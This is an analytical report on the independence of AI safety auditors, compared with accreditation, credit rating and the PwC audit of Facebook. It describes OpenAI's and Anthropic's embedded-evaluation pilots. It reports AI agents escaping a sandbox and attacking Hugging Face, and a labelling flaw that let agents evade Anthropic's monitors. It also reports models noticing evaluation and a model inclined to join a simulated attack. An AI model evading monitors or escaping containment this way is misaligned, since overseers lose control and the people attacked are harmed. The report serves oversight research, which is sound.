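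The comparison with cars is imperfect because developers suffer from some of their own faults, while drivers hardly suffer from their own exhaust fumes. A company whose models are easy to steal has good reason to want an honest security audit, but it has less reason to want one for harms that fall on outsiders. The Chilean results partly fit this distinction. Pass rates rose for safety checks as well as for emissions, but Barahona and colleagues found no increase in accidents. They suggest that drivers may still have learned about faulty brakes from the inspection and had them repaired. A fee is probably most dangerous where the public would bear the harm, as when a model helps someone make a weapon.

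### Other work for the same client

Consulting can make an audit client valuable to the auditor, as repair work did with New York's drivers. Short and Toffel's *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring* lists the chance to sell other services among the conditions that make private monitors more lenient. Raji and colleagues cite research in which financial auditors did worse work when a client was willing to buy other services from them in future. They also cite a study in which pay consultants recommended higher salaries for chief executives when they offered those executives additional services.

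However, another study in the same review found that such opportunities could reduce the quality of statutory audits but had no effect on the quality of independent experts' reports for takeover targets. The type of work may explain the difference, or the people who rely on the experts' reports may examine them more closely.

Apollo and Accenture both have commercial ties to AI developers beyond their audits, Apollo through its monitoring software and Accenture through its wider business with Anthropic. These ties make a client worth more to the evaluator than its audit fees, so a rule that covered only those fees would not address the full incentive to report favorable findings. Neither tie proves that a finding has been or will be biased.

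### Reputation and liability

Defenders of client payment argue that an auditor's whole business depends on its reputation. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, a study of credit ratings, describes the argument that a rating agency would have little left to sell if investors stopped trusting it, so no single fee could be worth the risk. On this view, the potential loss in the inequality is so large that even a small chance of detection should keep the auditor honest.

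An auditor's concern for its reputation does limit how far a fee can change its findings. A developer that hires an outside auditor is partly buying credibility, which an auditor known to approve everything cannot provide. Reputation may be why S&P's ratings rose by only a fraction of a category. It should deter gross dishonesty more than small favours on doubtful points, which outsiders would struggle to distinguish from ordinary disagreement.

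Reputation works only if somebody notices the mistake, though. Buyers have no easy way to tell a careful audit from a careless one, and sometimes it takes a disaster to reveal the difference. Short and colleagues describe a Pakistani factory that passed an audit of its working conditions in 2012. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows, which the audit standard did not allow.

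A reputation for leniency can also win an auditor business if customers want leniency. In Chile, pass rates at existing stations began to rise at least two quarters before a new competitor opened. Barahona and colleagues suggest that the stations were building a reputation for easy passes before the competitor arrived. As long as developers choose their AI auditors, an auditor's reputation among developers affects its income more directly than its reputation among the public.

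The other source of discipline, the threat of lawsuits or regulatory penalties, also has a mixed record. New York's regulators audited every inspection station in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended another 109, yet Bennett and colleagues found signs of leniency in the data for those years. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had a famous name and much to lose when it audited Enron, the American energy company. According to Raji and colleagues, it was widely thought that the firm's fear of losing this lucrative client, which also bought its consulting services, contributed to accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion.

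Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors" that would shield good-faith AI auditors and safety researchers from certain legal risks. This makes sense for researchers who might otherwise be sued for probing a model. A broad safe harbor would also give auditors less to lose by hiding a fault, so it matters that the proposal would avoid a gap in liability and protect only auditors who follow established practices.

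### What accreditors' dues may do

The dues colleges pay their accreditors create a different incentive from audit fees. A college pays dues whether its last review went well or badly, and one college's dues are too small a share of a large accreditor's income to explain much leniency.

The reaction of other members could matter more. If a severe decision persuaded 40 of 750 members paying equal dues to look for a more lenient accreditor, more than 5% of the dues would be at risk. Accreditors have had little reason to fear this so far, but they will have more once the new federal rule makes it easier for members to leave.

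Dues might also influence which sanction an accreditor chooses. A college on probation still pays dues, but one that loses accreditation does not, so an accreditor has a financial reason to keep a weak college on probation. The amounts are small, however, and an accreditor may have much better reasons to give a college time to recover.

The Council for Higher Education Accreditation (CHEA, 2024) acknowledges that people in government wonder how accreditors can effectively judge the colleges that fund them. Its main answer is that accreditors should undergo outside review themselves, including CHEA's own voluntary review. This might catch an accreditor with poor procedures, but CHEA conducts its reviews on behalf of colleges, so the sector that pays the accreditors also judges them.

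Researchers do not appear to have measured whether dues make accreditors more lenient. That would be hard to measure because accreditors generally charge the colleges they review, and accreditation has had no clean change of payer like S&P's in 1974. The new federal rule may offer a partial substitute, since researchers could compare how the same accreditor treats similar failings before and after the rule takes effect in July 2027.

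## Developer control over access, staff and scope

A developer can influence an assessment it isn't paying for if it controls the auditor's staffing and access. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for the six-week assessment its staff were due to start in early December 2026, but OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, controls which models and records they can study, and decides whether they may see anything else.

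Developer control is clearest in embedded assessments, partly because some assessors have published their terms. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR carried out the first in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic looking for ways around the company's monitoring of its own AI agents. The monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code. Changing one setting altered the label, so an agent could have worked unobserved. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

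In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, went into OpenAI to investigate the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. They had planned two days on site, and OpenAI agreed to further visits that brought the total to six. The investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. In both cases, outsiders learned things they could not have learned from public documents, but the developer decided what they could examine.

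### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised that independent evaluators would work inside the company permanently, free from its editorial control, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026). They would get desks, company laptops and the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged "employee-like access" the same day. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

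Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. The arrangements with METR and Accenture are a real start on its pledge. Their weakness is that Anthropic, which made the commitment alone and chose both evaluators, could end either arrangement. Amodei now wants legislation on frontier AI to cover embedded evaluators. A law could make their presence permanent, but it would also have to settle who chooses them and what they may see.

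OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. Mowshowitz approves of all four choices but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. He points out that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention the September pledge. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

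### Choosing the assessor and the question

In a voluntary arrangement, the developer decides whether to invite an auditor. Charnock and colleagues warn that it may be more willing to do so when it expects favorable findings. It could also give auditors access only to its best-run safety systems, much as HireVue controlled the scope of its own audit.

OpenAI has long chosen what outside assessors test while leaving them some freedom over methods. Its *strengthening safety with external testing* describes earlier work as open-ended, with each team applying its own methods to a particular capability or risk. For GPT-5, the subjects included deception, long autonomous tasks, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. Constantin reported that in September 2026, ten days after Altman's pledge, the company published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work.

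METR's part of the new pilot divides the decisions similarly. OpenAI selected its largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Within that run and the agreed access and resources, METR sets its own priorities and chooses which experiments to try. This gives METR considerable freedom, and the largest run is a sensible place to look for problems, but METR would not find one that arose only in another run.

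Apollo's assignment is to test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' controls, that demanding tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Specific claims make an assessment easier to judge, because readers can check whether the evidence supports each one, but claims left off the list go untested.

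The OpenAI pilots focus on how models behave and whether the company would notice misbehaviour. Charnock and colleagues also want outsiders to test the sandboxes and permissions meant to contain AI agents. In September they knew of no embedded assessment that had tried this, although OpenAI's agents had escaped from a sandbox and then attacked Hugging Face. Developers may be especially reluctant to open these systems to outsiders, since a detailed account of how containment works would also help someone trying to defeat it.

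### What OpenAI agreed to provide

OpenAI gives each assessor the access that OpenAI thinks the assessment needs. This can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training.

| Assessor | Length | Main access | Payment and resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months, with six staff | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | Fee unclear; OpenAI provides tools and computing time |
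| Goodfire | Unclear | The inner workings of models, mainly to monitor and debug training | Unclear |
| METR | Unclear; two assessments intended | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | METR takes no cash from developers |
| Transluce | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety documents | No fee; OpenAI provides computing time, devices and workspace |

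Apollo has the most time and, on paper, the broadest access. Transluce has the narrower task of finding out how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. It can read the models' raw reasoning and will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so OpenAI has an obvious interest in showing it whatever would be useful.

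An assessor may discover halfway through that it needs a record nobody thought to give it. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Charnock and colleagues recommend instead that the developer grant every request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and that it explain that reason to the assessor.

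Under OpenAI's protocols for the pilot, Transluce must first take a disagreement to its contact at OpenAI. It can then appeal to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can approach the committee directly if that fails. The committee is a better judge than the managers who run the models because it is separate from them, but it still belongs to the foundation that controls OpenAI. The procedure has no outside arbitrator. A dispute over access that took three weeks to settle would also use up half of Transluce's visit.

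Charnock and colleagues want serious concerns to go to a government body when a company's own oversight fails to deal with them. This would help with a dangerous finding, but it might be too slow for an ordinary disagreement over access. To handle those disagreements, the assessor mainly needs clear terms before the assessment starts.

### Approving assessors and speaking to staff

OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. States have a similar veto over the individual inspectors whom the International Atomic Energy Agency sends to their nuclear facilities, partly to protect industrial secrets. But a state that rejects an inspector has still agreed to inspections, whereas a developer hosting a voluntary assessment could reject several people and then let the project lapse. An evaluator that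 expects a veto might also leave its best-known critic of the company off the team, and outsiders would not know.

Once inside a company, assessors can learn a lot by talking to employees, who know which alerts people ignore and which written procedures nobody follows. Charnock and colleagues expect some employees to tell assessors about concerns they have not raised with management, while others may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels the assessors cannot see.

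OpenAI lets Apollo talk with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work, but Apollo may publish information from these conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule has a reasonable purpose, because engineers can be wrong or speak loosely in informal conversation.

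Requiring a developer to attest to what its employees tell an auditor causes the most difficulty when an employee is right and the developer would rather not confirm it. If an engineer told Apollo that nobody reads most of a monitoring system's alerts, OpenAI might decline to attest to that. Apollo could look for the alert records, but only if its agreed access covered them. Limits on access to records therefore make the limit on using conversations more serious.

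### Computing time and the next visit

Whoever supplies the computing time also influences how much an assessor can find. Suppose a model tries to disable its monitoring once in every 10,000 attempts at a task. An evaluator with enough computing time for 1,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing this happen. With 30,000 attempts, the chance rises to about 95%. A developer that provided the smaller amount could truthfully say that outsiders had tested the model and found nothing.

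Analysing records can be expensive too. The Hugging Face incident produced so much material that METR and Redwood had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Transluce will rely on OpenAI's computing resources throughout its pilot, and METR also accepts free use of developers' models. Few nonprofits could cover such costs, so refusing the help would probably mean less testing. Agreeing on a fixed allowance of computing and model use before the work starts would at least prevent a developer from cutting its support after an unwelcome early result.

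The prospect of a second assessment may affect an evaluator's independence more than anything the developer supplies during the first. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but have not settled the details. OpenAI has also reached a preliminary agreement with METR on another test of its monitoring. Both evaluators could therefore be writing up their first findings while the terms of the next assessment are still open. Future access can matter to them as much as future fees do to a paid auditor, because it may be the only way to do the research their staff joined to do.

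Nothing suggests that either organisation has softened a finding for this reason, but the incentive would be weaker if the developer had already committed to the next visit. Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment, with regular reviews as a temporary substitute and extra reviews after serious incidents or large changes. They acknowledge that often only the developer can see that something has happened to justify an extra review. Surprise inspections would avoid this problem, but they are hard to combine with vetting, supervised access and company-issued laptops.

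### Apollo's complaint against OpenAI

Less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the pilot, Apollo accused it of narrowing the work. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said the company was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decisions while discussions continued.

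The two statements can be partly reconciled. OpenAI had divided Apollo's assessment into two stages, and its published list of models and records covered only the first. Chen's reference to "initial access" could mean that OpenAI planned to give more access later. However, the list included several models, both public and unreleased, along with monitoring systems and the behaviour they had flagged. Access to one part of one model's training would be much less than that, even for a first stage.

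If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo can't complete its assignment. One of the four claims concerns whether models attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them for ordinary work, and records from training cannot show that. Faisal quotes a memo in which Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, similarly judged that Apollo had too little access to assess the claims, and less than OpenAI had announced. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo went ahead anyway, presumably because limited access seemed better than none.

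Talks were still under way on 5 December, so OpenAI may yet widen Apollo's access. Apollo had at least secured the right to describe its working conditions publicly, which *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls an essential part of the agreement. Without it, the public might have learned of the problem only from a final report that left some questions unanswered, or not at all.

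The dispute is also some evidence that evaluators who need access won't necessarily keep quiet to protect it, since Apollo criticised its host at the start of a four-month project. But complaining about access is easier than publishing a damaging finding, because every evaluator benefits from better access and most of Apollo's peers would agree. Chen's irritation suggests that even this kind of complaint can strain the relationship.

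### Why developers want limits

Developers have good reasons to control what outsiders see. Someone who steals a model's files can run it without the developer's safeguards, and a visitor who learns how the developer trains its models leaves with knowledge valuable to rivals, even without copying anything. Embedded assessors may also overhear conversations unrelated to their work. Charnock and colleagues accept these risks but argue that working on site can be safer than testing from outside, because the developer does not have to send credentials for sensitive systems over the internet. The developer can also issue its own laptops, log what visitors do and check what they take away.

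When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank gives inspectors a lockable room and read-only access to the relevant systems. That this arrangement works suggests security is a better reason to control what leaves the building than to restrict what an assessor can read inside it.

Lawyers may worry more that assessors' notes could become evidence in a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues mention a case in which a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that invites outsiders to document its weaknesses may be creating such evidence, while a competitor that refuses creates none. This puts the more open company at a disadvantage, which is one of the better arguments for making such assessments compulsory for all developers.

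Hosting assessors also takes up the time of engineers, lawyers and security staff, but that burden looks small next to the losses from a serious failure. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

The lack of established standards is a more temporary difficulty. Nuclear plants and banks know roughly what an inspector will ask for, because regulators have been inspecting them for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and a federal banking regulator keeps staff permanently at the largest banks. AI developers have no comparable custom for deciding which training records to open or how many engineers to make available. A small pilot is a reasonable way to find out, but if OpenAI announced one scope and provided another, the lack of standards would not excuse it.

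### The risk of cultural capture

People who work inside an organisation for months may come to see its problems as its staff do. This is often called cultural capture, and it can happen without payment or threats. An assessor who shares an office with engineers learns why a safeguard is late and how hard they are working on it. That knowledge is useful, but it can also make a missing safeguard seem more forgivable than it would to an outsider. Research on expert witnesses who come to feel part of a legal team gives some reason to expect this, though nobody appears to have measured it among AI evaluators.

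There is more direct evidence for Apollo's view that testing from outside is not enough. During one stage of training OpenAI's o3, the rate at which it explicitly mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20%. Apollo's research suggests that the final version of a model may show no visible trace of behaviour that was detectable earlier in training. Anthropic's own automated tests missed severe misalignment in an experimental model that was strongly inclined to join a simulated attack on Hugging Face. METR needed to know how Anthropic's systems worked to discover that changing one setting could hide an agent from the company's monitors.

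Embedding auditors seems worth the risk of capture, at least for problems that outsiders cannot otherwise find. The risk probably depends on how long the auditors stay. METR's evaluator had three weeks at Anthropic, which is little time to form personal ties. A permanent team would know the systems far better, but it would also have years to form such ties.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators who work off-site should periodically review the findings of those who work on the developer's premises. This would take few resources and would help correct conclusions that have gradually become too generous. But the reviewers would need to see the underlying evidence, and the developer's security rules may keep much of it in the building. For the check to be effective, the developer would have to let a few reviewers visit briefly and read everything the resident team has read.

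## Self-study reports and other evidence supplied by the assessed

Even an auditor with generous access spends much of its time reading what the assessed organisation has written about itself. Colleges write self-studies and AI developers write risk reports, and outsiders usually start from those documents. The college or developer chooses which figures to include, how to define them and which problems to mention.

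### Writing and checking a self-study

A college usually spends a year or more on its self-study. Its leaders appoint a steering committee of professors and administrators, which divides the accreditor's standards among working groups. Each group gathers evidence that the college meets the standards assigned to that group, such as committee minutes, budgets, course reviews and samples of student work. The committee edits the groups' drafts into a single report, asks staff and students for comments, and sends the report to the reviewers some weeks before they visit.

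The visit typically lasts about three days. A small team of volunteers can check whether the budget agrees with the audited accounts, whether professors have heard of the policies described in the report, and whether students get answers from the advising office. These checks catch fabrications and written policies that were never put into practice.

Reviewers are much less likely to catch an error in the data behind a table. Suppose a college calculates its retention rate after removing everyone who left in the first month. The table looks normal, and the people the reviewers interview believe it. To find the mistake, a reviewer would have to recalculate the rate from student records, and a three-day visit leaves little time for that. Selective evidence is also hard to spot. A department that submits its ten best essays shows only that some students write well. Deliberate falsehoods can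 get through in the same way, as false job-placement figures did at some for-profit colleges that later failed.

### What accreditors do with outcome data

Federal data can give accreditors only a partly independent check on a self-study, because colleges themselves report their graduation and retention figures to the government. Figures on loan defaults come from the government's own records. Accreditors differ in who sets the target. The accreditor for western community colleges requires each college to set its own benchmarks and stretch goals. The northwestern accreditor requires reviewers to compare a college with similar ones, but it has asked colleges to suggest the comparison group.

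Ithaka S+R's *Understanding the Impact of Data-Driven Accreditor Practices on Student Outcomes* (2026) examined whether students did better after accreditors began to use such data more systematically. It looked at four practices: a public dashboard, a public report on outcomes, a policy of comparing colleges with their peers, and an internal dashboard for reviewers. It compared colleges before and after their accreditor adopted any of these, with colleges whose accreditors had not yet done so as the control group. The study used data from 2014 to 2023 and adjusted for differences such as college size, endowment and the share of low-income students.

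At four-year colleges, the share of full-time students who returned for a second year rose by 0.5 percentage points, or about 30 students at a college of average size. The share of borrowers who defaulted within three years fell by 0.4 points. Graduation rates did not change significantly in the main analysis. Adopting more practices did not help. At the estimated rate of decline, both gains would disappear after roughly three years.

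Even these small effects are uncertain. Default rates were already moving differently at the two groups of colleges before the accreditors acted, so the result on default rates may have another cause. Ithaka S+R also had to leave out the Higher Learning Commission, a large accreditor that had used internal dashboards since 2010 and so offered no "before" period. With only six accreditors left, an unrelated reform at one of them could distort the results. The dates are uncertain too. According to the study, the southern accreditor has used internal dashboards since 2018, but the analysis treats 2021 as the starting year.

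The study measured student outcomes, not whether reviewers found more errors in self-studies, so better data might still help reviewers find those errors. But an accreditor that sees a bad figure often asks the college to explain it. In 2023, the Middle States Commission on Higher Education requested 81 supplementary reports about student achievement, which the colleges wrote themselves.

### What AI developers write about themselves

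The nearest AI equivalent of a self-study is the system card, a document developers publish with a new model to describe its abilities, safeguards and test results. Some developers also write risk reports, which cover several models and the company's own use of them. A safety case goes further by arguing, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Brundage and colleagues note that public documents rarely give the exact conditions of a test or enough detail to tell whether the developer softened or withheld bad results. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that AI companies generally do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could check. Colleges at least have to address a list of standards that someone else approved. It is also hard to tell whether a model that does well on a developer's alignment tests is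 well behaved or has learned in training to pass them.

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, with very different amounts of evidence. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. For the October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Reviewers who see only the report will usually miss incorrect figures in it, though they can still find weak arguments.

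Such a review can still catch a lot, as a report from February 2026 shows. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, this argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

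With 16 people, one misclassified answer changes the result by about six percentage points. Even a unanimous "no" would have been weak evidence, because if one in six of all such employees would have said "yes", a random sample of 16 would still have missed them all about 5% of the time.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but said it would probably have rejected it if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because its own tests suggested that the model could not do the research in question, as did the lack of public reports of that research being automated.

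### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), from most to least reliant on trust in the developer. AAL-1 is an audit of a particular system over a limited period, and they consider it the best that current practice achieves. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company, has to trust that it is accurate and complete, and learns little about how the rest of the company behaves.

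At AAL-2 the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole organisation. It can check managers' statements against records, but it still has to trust that the records are genuine and that nobody has left out important ones.

An AAL-3 auditor would assume even less and examine more of the company's systems and procedures, but it would still have to assume that the company was not organising a serious deception, since only AAL-4 would rule that out. At AAL-4, verification would be continuous and the auditor would no longer depend on the company's honesty about anything important. The auditor would still have to trust its own instruments, which the developer's engineers might understand better than the auditor did.

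Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The scale is useful because the term "independently audited" is otherwise vague. Its main danger is that customers may read the level as a grade for the developer's safety. The level describes only the strength of the audit, so an auditor could conclude from a careful AAL-2 audit that a company is dangerous.

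The higher levels also protect against honest mistakes. Anthropic's miscounted answer was presumably an accident, and an auditor that sees the raw survey responses can find an accidental error as easily as a deliberate one.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In autumn 2026 METR tried to establish how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. The answer matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic reaches this threshold when its models improve twice as fast as before and AI automation is a plausible cause. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October.

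METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably getting better at clearly defined tasks at roughly double the pace of an earlier period, which ran from March 2024 to October 2025. METR said that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising. The conclusion draws on METR's calculations, documents it read and statements from Anthropic's staff, and these three kinds of evidence deserve different amounts of trust.

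METR's own testing was a statistical analysis of scores that Anthropic had produced on an internal index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. METR did not try the unreleased models, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that it did not ask to. Since October 2025 the scores had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR could therefore check whether the scores supported a claim of acceleration, but it relied on Anthropic for the scores themselves.

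METR read far more evidence than it gathered through its own tests. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it read, which includes measurements from different stages of training, figures on computing power and forecasts for a future model. METR concluded from these records that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

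METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, which was especially useful. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. From numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could find this without running a model because the private version included the numbers.

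The least certain evidence was what staff said. METR held about 15 interviews. One researcher said that AI could implement ideas so quickly that people now tried many they would once have skipped. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the acceleration. In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR rightly treated the polls as very loose evidence, because people can work much faster without the company's models improving at the same rate.

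METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration in AI R&D at Anthropic. This was a subjective judgement, Anthropic's employees disagreed among themselves about the share, and, as Cotra notes, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

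In October, Anthropic had presented evaluators as a solution to this problem. It could not publish everything relevant to safety, so it would let outsiders see the material and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions". For this assessment, the public mostly received the conclusions. Readers have more reason to trust METR than Anthropic's own summary, since METR had less to gain from a particular answer, but they still have to accept much that they cannot check.

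Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe. Anthropic dropped the check halfway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. Any statement Anthropic makes about that division therefore still rests on its own word.

### PricewaterhouseCoopers and Facebook

Facebook's privacy assessments show the risk when a paid assessor starts from the client's description of itself. In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly making it public. The resulting order, final in 2012, required Facebook to obtain an independent assessment of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC).

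PwC's task was to examine a written assertion by Facebook's management that the privacy programme worked. PwC tested some of the company's controls itself, but Facebook had designed and described them. An assessor can confirm that a company follows every step of its procedure without checking whether the procedure protects anyone.

PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively in the two years to February 2017. In December 2015, *The Guardian* reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, was using data harvested from Facebook users through a personality quiz. Facebook told the firm to delete the data and accepted its written assurance that it had done so. In 2018, journalists reported that Cambridge Analytica had kept at least some of it. Facebook estimated that the quiz had exposed the data of up to 87 million people.

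The FTC released only a heavily redacted version of PwC's report, which does not show whether Facebook had told PwC about Cambridge Analytica. PwC might have argued that its job was to assess Facebook's programme, not the honesty of every outside firm that used Facebook's data. But a privacy programme that takes a third party's word that it has deleted data has an obvious weakness, and PwC's favourable report gave the FTC no reason to look for it.

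In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken the FTC's 2012 order. The new order contains requirements that the FTC could have asked for in 2012. The assessor must gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and may not rely primarily on management's assertions. Facebook also may not mislead the assessor.

AI evaluators use similar assurances. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR asked the company to make certain statements about the models the report covered. A signed statement is a useful starting point because it commits the company to specific claims and makes a falsehood harder to excuse later, but the auditor still has to find out whether those claims are true.

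### Interviews, samples and independent tests

An auditor can find out what managers have left out by interviewing staff in private. It should choose the interviewees itself from a full staff list, ask several of them the same question and keep their names from their managers. One interview is not enough: in METR's interviews, one researcher's account would have pointed to AI and another's to hiring. Interviews are most useful for learning which records to request. Talking to the employees who dealt with outside apps might have led PwC to Cambridge Analytica. Requesting records is more important at OpenAI because of restrictions on publishing what employees tell an assessor.

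Random sampling stops the developer from choosing the examples. Suppose a developer says that its staff investigate every serious alert about its AI agents, but they ignore 5%. An auditor who picks 60 alerts at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that staff ignored. If the developer picks the 60, the auditor may find none. Random samples are less likely to catch rare failures. If staff ignore only one alert in 200, a random sample of 60 has about a 26% chance of including one, so the auditor should also look closely at the alerts that would matter most.

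A sample cannot reveal what was left off the list it was drawn from. METR found a setting that escaped Anthropic's monitoring. An agent that used it would have produced no alerts, so even a very large sample of alerts would not have revealed it. The auditor therefore needs to compare the list with records the developer compiled for another purpose. If the monitor recorded far less activity than the auditor would expect from the company's computing bills, some activity is missing from the monitor's records.

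The most direct way for an auditor to rely less on the developer is to run its own tests. METR's tests, unlike the survey, gave it a reason to accept Anthropic's conclusion in February. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also lists tests that METR ran on models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba without their involvement. METR could do this because the companies had released the models for anyone to download. Even with an unreleased model, an evaluator can write its own questions and decide in advance what counts as a pass. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have this freedom and not just confirm results on measures the company chose.

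### Why auditors still need self-assessment

Defenders of self-study say it is worth doing even if no outsider ever reads it. Professors who have to show what their students learn may discover that nobody has been checking. A developer writing a safety case may likewise find that an important step in its argument has no evidence behind it. An auditor who ignored the developer's account would also waste time rediscovering problems its staff already knew about.

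Outside criticism can also improve a self-assessment. METR told Anthropic to survey more people, offer more detailed answer choices and change the framing of its questions. METR expected the public version of the February report to reflect the changes they had discussed. If an outside team had written its own report instead, Anthropic would have been left with the same poor survey.

The practical argument is even stronger. No auditor can repeat a large training run to check whether the developer described it correctly, and few have the resources to repeat every test. Financial auditors do not re-enter every transaction either. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic came to about half a year's work for one person, compared with the output of an entire company.

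An auditor who cannot reproduce everything can still reproduce the results on which its conclusion depends. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, these included the benchmark scores of a few unreleased models. Rerunning some of the benchmarks on two or three of those models would have taken far less work than repeating the company's research, and would have tested whether the scores were right.

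## Reviewers with ties to the organisations they review

Rerunning a benchmark can show whether a score is right, but someone still has to judge whether it is good enough. In both accreditation and AI evaluation, the people who make such judgements often have friends or former colleagues at the organisation under review, or might work there later.

### How colleges judge one another

A dean who reviews another college this year may have to host a visiting team next year. Experienced reviewers can also become commissioners, usually while keeping their college jobs.

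The colleges often also elect the commissioners. At the Southern Association of Colleges and Schools Commission on Colleges, each member college has one vote in electing a board of 77. Federal law requires at least one public member for every six others, so this board needs 11 public members, and the other 66 can come from colleges it oversees. Public members and their spouses, parents, children and siblings may not work for, own, advise or help govern any of those colleges. This rule covers only current ties, so unless the accreditor has a stricter one, a college president could become a public member a month after retiring.

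Since 1992 the law has also separated accreditors from the trade associations that lobby for colleges. An association's leaders may not choose the accreditor's board, colleges must pay dues to each body separately, and the accreditor must set its own budget. These rules prevent a lobby group from running an accreditor, but colleges can still run one because their presidents can sit on the board as individuals.

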